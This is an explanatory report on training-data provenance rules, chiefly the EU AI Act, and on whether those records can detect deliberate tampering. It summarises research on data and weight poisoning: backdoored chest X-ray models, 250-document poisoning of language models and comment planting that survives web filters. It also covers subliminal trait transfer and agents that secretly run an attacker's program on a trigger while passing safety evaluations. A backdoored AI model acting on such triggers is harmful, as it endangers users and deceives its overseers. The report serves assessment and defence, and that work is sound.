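# Training data provenance rules and whether they can detect deliberate tampering

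## What provenance records show and what an assessor must decide

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who held them and what each holder did to them before training. Laws, medical device rules and public purchasing terms increasingly require developers of artificial intelligence to keep this record. A data governance duty is a legal or contractual obligation to manage and document training, validation and test data. The regulators' reviewers, auditors and purchasing officers who check compliance with these duties often work from a file that the developer wrote. Someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model through the data that the file describes, and the file might look no different afterwards.

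*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, projected from security research, involving a radiology model used across a hospital network. During routine data contributions, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million. The model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups than in others. Nobody raises an alarm because the errors resemble known health care disparities, and only a retrospective epidemiological review years later reveals the cause.

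The model in this example could have a complete compliance file in which every entry is true. The file would list the contributing hospitals, the collection dates, the radiologists who labelled the images, the cleaning steps and the test results. The altered images did come from a contributing hospital on the dates given, and the model did score well on its test. An assessor could verify every entry and still approve a model that overlooks cancers.

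### How altered data become altered behaviour

To train a model of this kind, developers collect scans and label each one, for example as "tumour" or "no tumour". A training algorithm runs a scan through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce a measure of error called the loss. After many repetitions, the parameters encode whatever patterns in the scans helped to predict the labels. The procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect disease from patterns that somebody put there on purpose.

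Developers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set, or development set, to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They hold back the test set for a final estimate of how well the model will perform on new cases. If the sets overlap, memorised answers can raise the model's score. In *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from four countries, including the NSA, tell developers to keep the sets separate.

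Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the model learns something its developer or users did not intend. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the model and its parameters. They also note that an attacker at the training stage may control the labels or the code of the learning algorithm. Provenance records that cover only the data therefore don't cover every way an attacker can tamper with training.

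A backdoor, called a "trojan" in some of the literature, is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger can be as simple as a square of white pixels in the corner of a picture. Vassilev and colleagues point out that it has to be rare in ordinary use, or the model's normal performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. In the lung cancer scenario, the trigger is the patient's demographic group, which is much less noticeable than a white square.

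Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, built a backdoor into a model that reads chest X-rays for several diseases. They did this by putting images with a few changed pixels into the training set, and took no part in the training itself. They measured results by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the classes. With a three-by-three-pixel trigger, the model scored 1.00 on images that carried the trigger, so the planted response was almost perfectly reliable. The same model still scored 0.85 on clean images, and a test set of ordinary scans would have shown only that score.

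Drawing the test set at random from the same contributed pool does not help much either. An altered scan that lands in the test set keeps the attacker's label, so a model that has learned the backdoor is marked correct for giving the planted answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year research programme by the US intelligence agency IARPA, states that such backdoors stay dormant during normal testing.

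### What goes into a provenance record

The World Wide Web Consortium defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, a definition that the astronomers' standards group IVOA (2017) adopts. This information can help an assessor judge the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness, but the assessor must still make the judgment.

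In practice, a provenance record for machine learning is a list of fields. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists the type and source of the data, whether they are real or synthetic, how they were collected, by whom and when, how they were split into training, validation and test sets, and the proportion of each class in each set. If the developer started from someone else's pre-trained model, the record also covers that model's origin. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, would add stable web addresses and timestamps for material from the internet, the name of the model that generated each synthetic sample, and a log of every filter and transformation applied. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) includes cryptographic hashes or signatures at various points in the supply chain, so that a later reader can tell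 whether a file has changed.

A provenance record's level of detail matters as much as which fields it has. Many developers describe an image dataset in a data card, a short document about the dataset as a whole. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) notes that data cards do not cover the origin and modifications of individual images. The paper also distinguishes provenance, which traces how data came to be as they are, from ordinary metadata, which describe their current format, size and structure. An assessor will find files labelled as provenance that are full of ordinary metadata. A common format may reduce the confusion. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a cross-industry draft to public review in May 2026. The draft aims to standardize how organizations track the origin, movement, integrity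 and quality of data.

Even a record for each image would not help the hospital in the example. If a technician changes the pixels before the hospital exports the scan, the first entry in the record accurately describes the altered image.

### Origin, integrity and harmlessness

People often use the word "provenance" to cover three assurances, but one can hold without the others. Origin is where the data came from. Integrity means that the data have not changed since somebody recorded them. Harmlessness means that the content teaches the model nothing unwanted.

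A provenance record can correctly state the source of data that has been altered. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the domains behind some of those addresses have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace the pictures, and a developer who follows the list then downloads the substitutes from the recorded address. NSA's guidance recommends a hash for each item, which would expose the swap.

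The guidance also describes how data from a correctly recorded source can still be harmful. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. A malicious editor can change pages shortly before a snapshot, so that the false text is included before other editors correct it. According to one analysis the guidance cites, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A developer who trains on the snapshot can truthfully record its source and date, and the download's hash will match that of the published file, because the false text was already in the file when Wikipedia published it.

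The altered lung scans illustrate the same point about integrity. Suppose the developer hashes every scan on the day of delivery, checks the hashes again on the day of training, and finds that they all match. This shows that nobody changed the scans between those dates, but the technician altered them long before delivery, so the check can't detect the tampering.

No comparable check exists for harmlessness, partly because harmlessness depends on what a later training run makes of the data as well as on the data themselves. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a study of synthetic data, concludes that provenance alone does not establish whether keeping or removing a particular generated example improves a later model. That study concerned quality rather than sabotage, but the same limitation applies to both. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026)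 reports a clearer example, an attack on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which developers of brain–computer interfaces often take from public collections. The attacker chooses and alters recordings before their public release. The tampering is effectively invisible at that point, and the backdoor forms only when a later developer adapts a model to a new person.

"Integrity" can mean much more than "this file has not changed". NSA's guidance quotes a US intelligence definition under which data integrity includes how far people can trust the data because of their provenance and lineage. Banerjee and Aarne use "AI integrity" to mean that the whole system is free of secret or unauthorised modification. A developer who writes "data integrity verified" may only have compared some hashes, so the assessor has to ask which sense the developer meant.

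### Five cases of tampering

Who does the tampering, and at what point, decides which entries in a file could possibly reflect it. Five cases cover the main routes:

- Outside planting: a stranger puts material in public sources that the developer later collects, as when the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and so, in Banerjee and Aarne's account, backdoored the language model DeepSeek R1.
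- Supplier tampering: a data vendor, labelling contractor or contributing hospital alters data before delivery, for instance a contractor who leaves every picture untouched and falsifies some of the labels, an attack that *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) sets out for image classifiers.
- Insider tampering: someone with authorised access changes the data or the training run inside the developer, as an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly did by manipulating code to sabotage model training.
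- Inherited tampering: the planted behaviour arrives in a pre-trained model, or in data generated by one, as when a hospital adapts a commercial medical model that somebody had already poisoned at the vendor.
- Provider tampering: the developer itself plants the behaviour and writes the compliance file, much as Volkswagen built cars that cheated emissions tests and then submitted them for approval.

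In the EU AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The technician in the lung cancer example counts here as a supplier because the technician works for a contributing hospital, not the developer, although Abtahi and colleagues call the technician an insider.

Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "subliminal learning", an unusual way for a model to inherit tampering. One model generates innocuous data, and a second model trained on those data picks up a trait of the first that the data never mention. This happens only when both models derive from the same base model. They want a record of which model produced each synthetic sample because reading the samples would not reveal the problem, but knowing their source might raise suspicion.

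It is hard to say how often any of this happens outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Banerjee and Aarne hold that attacks are already under way and cite the DeepSeek episode. The two positions are closer than they sound, since that episode was the work of one researcher, who co-wrote the published account. Neither position establishes how common attacks are, because the evidence for both would omit successful backdoors that nobody found. The case for taking provider tampering seriously, in particular, rests on analogy. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so safeguards restrain them less than they restrain a junior engineer.

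### Four questions for any set of rules

An assessor can put the same questions to a statute, a medical device rule or a purchasing contract, once for each of the five cases:

1. Do the rules require a record?
2. Would the record look different if tampering had occurred?
3. Does anyone other than its author check it?
4. Would that check expose the planted behaviour?

For the lung scans, the rules might require a provenance record and an outside body might review it. But the record would be accurate with or without the tampering, and the reviewer would only check that the facts stated in the file are correct. A summary of compliance would normally mention only the requirement and the outside review.

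Whether tampering would show in the record usually depends on timing, because a record can capture only changes made after someone starts keeping it. A stranger's edits to a web page come before the developer's first entry. So do a contractor's false labels, unless the contractor has earlier records that someone else can inspect. A pre-trained model may have had a backdoor since its release. In all these cases, the developer records the poisoned version as the original in good faith. Tampering is harder for an insider to hide, because the clean version may already have an entry that a later change would not match. The insider then has to rewrite the entry too, or pass the change off as routine cleaning. A provider that tampers does not have this problem, since it decides what the record contains.

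Independent checking helps only if the checker has access to the evidence. Reese and colleagues note that many organisations acquire models from vendors or open repositories with little or no view of the training data, so their programme concentrated on inspecting finished models. A reviewer who sees only the developer's description of the data can check that description for gaps and contradictions, but would need the scans, and probably some idea of what to look for, to find altered pixels.

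All four questions concern detection, which means learning that tampering has occurred. Record-keeping rules can also serve prevention, deterrence and tracing, which are easy to mistake for detection. Requiring two people to approve every change to a dataset prevents some tampering. Requiring a named person to sign each change may deter it, since insiders have prosecution to fear; Banerjee and Aarne think the legal consequences already provide some deterrence. Tracing starts with a suspicion and works backwards to the source. Banerjee and Aarne recommend transformation logs for investigations "if compromised data is later discovered", but the logs don't help anyone discover it.

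Tracing is still very useful to the hospital network. Once the epidemiologists have found the pattern of missed cancers, a record for each image would let the developer pull every scan from a given site and month and compare them with the hospital's own archive. With only a data card, the developer would know which hospitals had contributed but would have to search a million images.

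## How little altered data is needed and what it leaves visible

The lung cancer example assumes that 250 altered images can corrupt a model trained on a million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, arrived at the same number in an experiment on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would have to plant more documents in a larger training set, and people checking the data would be more likely to notice.

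Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The attack still worked on the largest models, although they had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.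 For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

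A data check that tolerates a small percentage of bad documents therefore does not protect against this kind of attack, and a reviewer who reads documents at random is unlikely to find an altered one. Attacks on narrower models can require even fewer altered documents. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study in which researchers planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 samples out of 450,000.

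For health care, Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack, with success rates typically of 60% or more. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, however, 100 documents were not enough. That experiment also tested only language models, so it is an extrapolation to say that 250 altered scans would be as effective in a set of a million as in a much smaller one. Abtahi and colleagues give their radiology scenario "medium" confidence, which they define as support from analogous studies in related fields.

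### What benchmark scores showed

Benchmarks can miss a planted behaviour even when it has no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

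This effect is modest and much weaker than the near-certain response of a typical backdoor. It still matters to an assessor because the benchmarks did not detect it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot serve as a primary safety signal.

Alber and colleagues found that comparing the model's medical statements with a structured database of biomedical knowledge worked fairly well as a check. It caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. Such a check needs a trusted reference for the subject. Medicine has one for many factual claims, but there is no equivalent list of correct answers for how an AI agent should behave on somebody's computer.

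### How planted text gets past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set. But an outsider has to place text on web pages that a developer will collect, and the text then has to survive the developer's cleaning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this happening with comments on public web pages.

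They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped planted text for real comments in saved copies of the pages. They then ran these copies through the cleaning steps behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for repetition, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training set is the product of the three figures:

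0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters removed most comments but did not single out the malicious ones, letting through 7.2% of genuine comments and 5.5% of planted ones. They screen for poor writing, and the planted text was not poorly written.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated commenting tools could manage. The attack is probably harder than they calculate. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. The estimate also relies on one developer's published filters, and other developers may clean their data differently.

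### Whether planted behaviour survives further training

Most models go through several more rounds of training after pretraining, and a backdoor can do harm only if it survives them. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic fine-tuning after pretraining, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

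Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested pretraining poisoning on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of clean fine-tuning. The poisoned data was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program when a user's request contained a trigger. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

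Ordinary testing would not have found the poisoning, because after pretraining the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. The most effective documents were also the least conspicuous, because they read as routine technical writing and contained no imitation conversations that a filter could search for.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents to work this well. Judging by the paper's figures for its smaller runs, 0.1% of the tokens was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The team did not try the file-path trigger at lower rates, so the minimum for that version is unknown. The 250-document result is therefore a fair standard for simple behaviour such as producing gibberish, but weaker evidence about harmful actions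 that must survive a full training process.

Graf and colleagues found that the effect of planted text faded more. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, again at 0.1% of tokens. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning. By contrast, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

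Model size also had opposite effects in the two experiments. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment but less of the company preference in Graf and colleagues'. This may be because a preference between two companies can surface in any conversation about them, so general fine-tuning might disturb it. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to push the model away from the planted response. Neither team tested that explanation, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An assessor shouldn't accept later fine-tuning as evidence that a backdoor has gone.

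Complicated behaviour seems harder to plant. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers gave poisoned practice tasks to coding agents that rewrite their own tools, to try to make them add a backdoor to other people's code. The full attack proved difficult on all three systems they tried. One model twice built tools that copied the backdoor, but only where the code already contained it. The agents did learn a subtler bad habit from another set of tasks, loading files unsafely when a safe method would have worked.

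### Data that contain nothing wrong

In the experiments so far, a reader with unlimited time could in principle have found the poisoned documents. Subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that never mention it, removes even that possibility. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

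1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw away any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on what is left.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. A preference for an animal is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful tendencies through generated data.

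Later studies found that more kinds of data can carry a trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new kinds of task, even after the researchers had filtered the data with fixed rules and with a second AI model as judge. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it, which suggests that the meaning of the text hardly matters. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) finds that data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples caused a behaviour, is not a reliable remedy.

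Nief and colleagues saw the effect only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. When they removed the instructions that the student saw at the start of each conversation, the wolf figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, which belong to unrelated families. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary prose did carry a trait between different architectures, so it is not settled whether traits can pass between unrelated models.

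Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each sample. This would let someone test that model for the trait, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* also suggests. This is one of the few cases where a provenance record does more than a close reading of the data.

Image models can inherit a backdoor through clean data too. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the labels on pictures that share some natural feature, without altering the pictures themselves. A model trained on those labels learns the backdoor. When a second developer trains a new model to imitate the first model's answers on clean pictures, the new model acquires the backdoor, even though the second developer's dataset has no false labels or altered pixels. The backdoor transfers only if some of the clean pictures have the feature the attacker chose.

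### Tampering that leaves the data alone

A person with access to a finished model can tamper with it without touching the training data, by editing the file that stores its parameters, or weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, were enough to turn a capable agent into one that obeys an attacker's trigger. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the technique needs no retraining and that the agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. An attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system.

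In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false biomedical facts without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this on 1,025 false facts.

A provenance record for the training data would be complete and correct in both cases. Reliably detecting such edits depends on comparing the model's weights with a trusted copy of the originals.

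*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A developer who downloads both a dataset and a checkpoint has to verify both, but a data governance duty may cover only the dataset.

### How often this happens outside the laboratory

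Apart from the DeepSeek episode, the published evidence comes almost entirely from researchers who attacked their own models. Microsoft has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight health care scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". No confirmed cases support their estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months.

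Criminals have uploaded harmful model files to public repositories, but these incidents can be mistaken for tampering with training data. In the nullifAI incident on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the attackers hid malicious code in the format of the model file. The code ran when somebody loaded the file, so the attack did not depend on anything the model had learned. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a safer file format reduces that risk but does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. A vendor's clean malware scan has the same limit.

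Poisoned training data may not be the most urgent attack on AI systems. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions in web pages or clinical notes that a deployed system reads as often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf. An assessor could reasonably treat training-time tampering as feasible, cheap in some forms and so far rarely confirmed.

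### What each case leaves behind

The five cases differ in what a careful reader of the data and the file could notice.

| Case | What might look wrong | What would look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside planting | An odd source: pages with open comment forms, or text that appeared shortly before collection | Address, date, hash and quality score |
| Supplier tampering | A wrong label, or a scan that differs from the hospital's own archive | Delivery records, number of files, and often the images themselves |
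| Insider tampering | A changed file, if somebody hashed it beforehand | The training data, if the insider edited only the weights |
| Inherited tampering | Weights that differ from the publisher's original, if somebody altered them after release | All the data that the developer added |
| Provider tampering | Nothing, unless someone outside holds independent evidence | The whole file |

An odd source is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary web data contain many odd sources. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as higher risk. A developer can do this only if its records include the collection date and it can still obtain the earlier copy.

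A wrong label is easier to judge, but only if someone with the right expertise checks that item. A radiologist might recognise a tumour that a contractor had labelled as healthy tissue. But real datasets also contain honest labelling mistakes, so a single false label can't show whether the contractor was careless or dishonest, and only a pattern across many labels would suggest intent.

If an insider poisons the data before anyone hashes it, later hash checks will show no changed files. Banerjee notes that poisoned examples can also leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

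Inherited tampering is worse for the developer who receives the model, because another company may hold the evidence, or it may no longer exist. If the publisher released the model with the backdoor in it, the developer's copy matches the original exactly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that backdoors in pre-trained models can survive later adaptation, and that signatures, hashes and bills of materials do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

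A provider that tampers can list the poisoned documents in the file and truthfully describe them as technical documentation, which is what Hu and colleagues' most effective documents looked like.

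## Checking a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and identifying people from biometric data. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those on toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment before sale.

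None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assessor in 2029 may therefore find a high-risk system that lawfully has no file under the Act. Retraining an old model on new data gives an attacker a new opportunity, but it is debatable whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

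Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and someone has poisoned its training data so that any CV containing a particular rare phrase rises to the top. An assessor who receives the compliance file would probably start with the data.

### The data duties in Article 10

Article 10 requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training, validation and test sets that meet certain quality criteria. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover "in particular":

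- (a) the relevant design choices
- (b) how the provider collected the data and where they came from, with the original purpose of collection for personal data
- (c) preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning, updating and aggregation
- (d) assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available
- (f) possible biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination
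- (g) measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- (h) gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance with the Act, and how to address them

All eight concern data quality or bias, and none requires the provider to find out whether somebody deliberately altered the data. The provider of the CV tool could truthfully state which employers supplied the CVs, who rated them and how its staff removed duplicates. Its answers would be the same with or without the poisoned CVs. The words "in particular" allow a provider to add tests for tampering but don't require them.

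The bias examination could find some tampering by accident. In the lung cancer example, comparing results by demographic group might reveal the missed cancers. The provider would probably conclude that the group was under-represented and add more scans. That might not help, since Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor in a language model. A bias examination would miss the phrase in the CVs because the phrase has no connection with sex, age or ethnicity.

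Providers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Under the European Union's Omnibus, they must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An investigator who suspects sabotage a year later may therefore be unable to repeat the bias check.

Paragraph 3 is a better basis for arguing that Article 10 covers tampering. It requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A false label is an error whoever made it, so a provider that could have found false labels but never looked has arguably breached the duty. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits "to the best extent possible", so an assessor who relies on the summary will expect more than the law requires.

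But poisoned data doesn't have to contain errors. An attacker could add the phrase only to the CVs of strong applicants, who deserve their high ratings. Paragraph 3 also requires "appropriate statistical properties", but adding 250 items to a set of a million changes any proportion by at most 0.025 percentage points.

Similarly, a provider must know about poisoning before listing it under item (h). A poisoned dataset is a shortcoming in the ordinary sense of the word because it could prevent a system from meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

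### Whose attacks Article 15 covers

The Act names data poisoning in Article 15(5). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks including data poisoning (manipulation of the training set) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" more broadly.

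The words "where appropriate" do not let a provider ignore data poisoning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the sentence as requiring a separate assessment of each component it mentions, including the training data and any pre-trained parts. The provider may decide that a particular measure is unnecessary, but only after weighing the system's purpose, the risks and the state of the art. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable. An assessor can therefore ask to see the provider's reasoning, and a file that never mentions data poisoning is incomplete even if no measures were needed.

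The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is a bigger problem. Read narrowly, it excludes an engineer who prepares training data, because that engineer has authorised access and works for the provider. Article 15(5) would then not require the provider to guard against sabotage by that engineer. The European Union's Omnibus also suggests this reading, since one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describes the risk as "attacks by third parties".

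Nolte and colleagues make two observations that support the narrow reading, though they make them for other reasons. First, Article 15(4), on accidental errors and faults, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while Article 15(5) requires only resilience. They suggest that the second standard is lower because a provider has less control over outside attackers. That explanation does not fit employees, whom a provider hires, supervises and can lock out of its systems. Second, Article 15(4) requires technical and organisational measures, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones, an omission that critics raised when the Act was a draft. Many safeguards against insiders are organisational, such as having a second person approve every change to a dataset.

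One can reasonably argue for the opposite reading. The sentence on data poisoning does not specify who carries out the attacks on the training set. An employee who plants a backdoor also exceeds what the employer authorised, and is legally a different person from the company. The recital on cybersecurity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, calls for "suitable measures, such as security controls", which would ordinarily include limits on what staff can change.

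The EU's older Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm a network, an information system or the people who use it, which is broad enough to include sabotage by staff. The AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of compliance with Article 15, and Nolte and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider definition applies. They are concerned with accidents, but their argument also covers sabotage by insiders.

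No court has had to apply the duty yet. An assessor would do better to ask for insider controls because the sentence on data poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker can be, and to expect some providers to dispute that reading.

Even the wide reading does not cover tampering by the provider. A provider cannot be an unauthorised third party to its own system, and Article 15(5) lets it choose its own defences. A provider that plants a backdoor may well breach other duties, such as the duty to write a file demonstrating compliance, but those breaches would matter once somebody knew about the backdoor.

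### What the technical file has to contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out the minimum contents of the file. The provider must describe the training data in general terms, including their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how they were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. This is roughly the level of detail in a data card. Annex IV does not require a record for each item or a hash of the dataset, so the file can be complete without any integrity checks.

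The file must include test logs and test reports, and the people responsible must date and sign the reports. Nobody has to sign a similar statement that the training data stayed unchanged between delivery and training. The security entry reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a provider could complete it by describing just its firewalls.

The file must also describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used or modified them. This is probably the most useful entry for inherited tampering, because it gives the assessor the name of a model to investigate.

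Under the European Union's Omnibus, small and medium-sized enterprises, and slightly larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV material on a simplified form. The Commission must draw up the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The amount of provenance detail in these companies' files will depend on what the form leaves out.

Suppliers may hold some of the evidence. The amended Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A labelling contractor supplies a service, so the duty covers it. Data are not on the list, so a company that only supplies old CVs could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. Suppliers who publish their components under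 a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads an open-source image classifier may therefore find that nobody is obliged to tell it how the classifier was trained.

### Who reads the file

Who checks a high-risk system before sale depends on the type of system. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own, under a procedure called internal control. The assessment of other systems may involve a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to check products before sale.

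| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

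The CV tool belongs in the first row. Under Article 43(2), which springlex.netlify.app (2024) reproduces, its provider uses internal control and no notified body takes part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page describes the procedure:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
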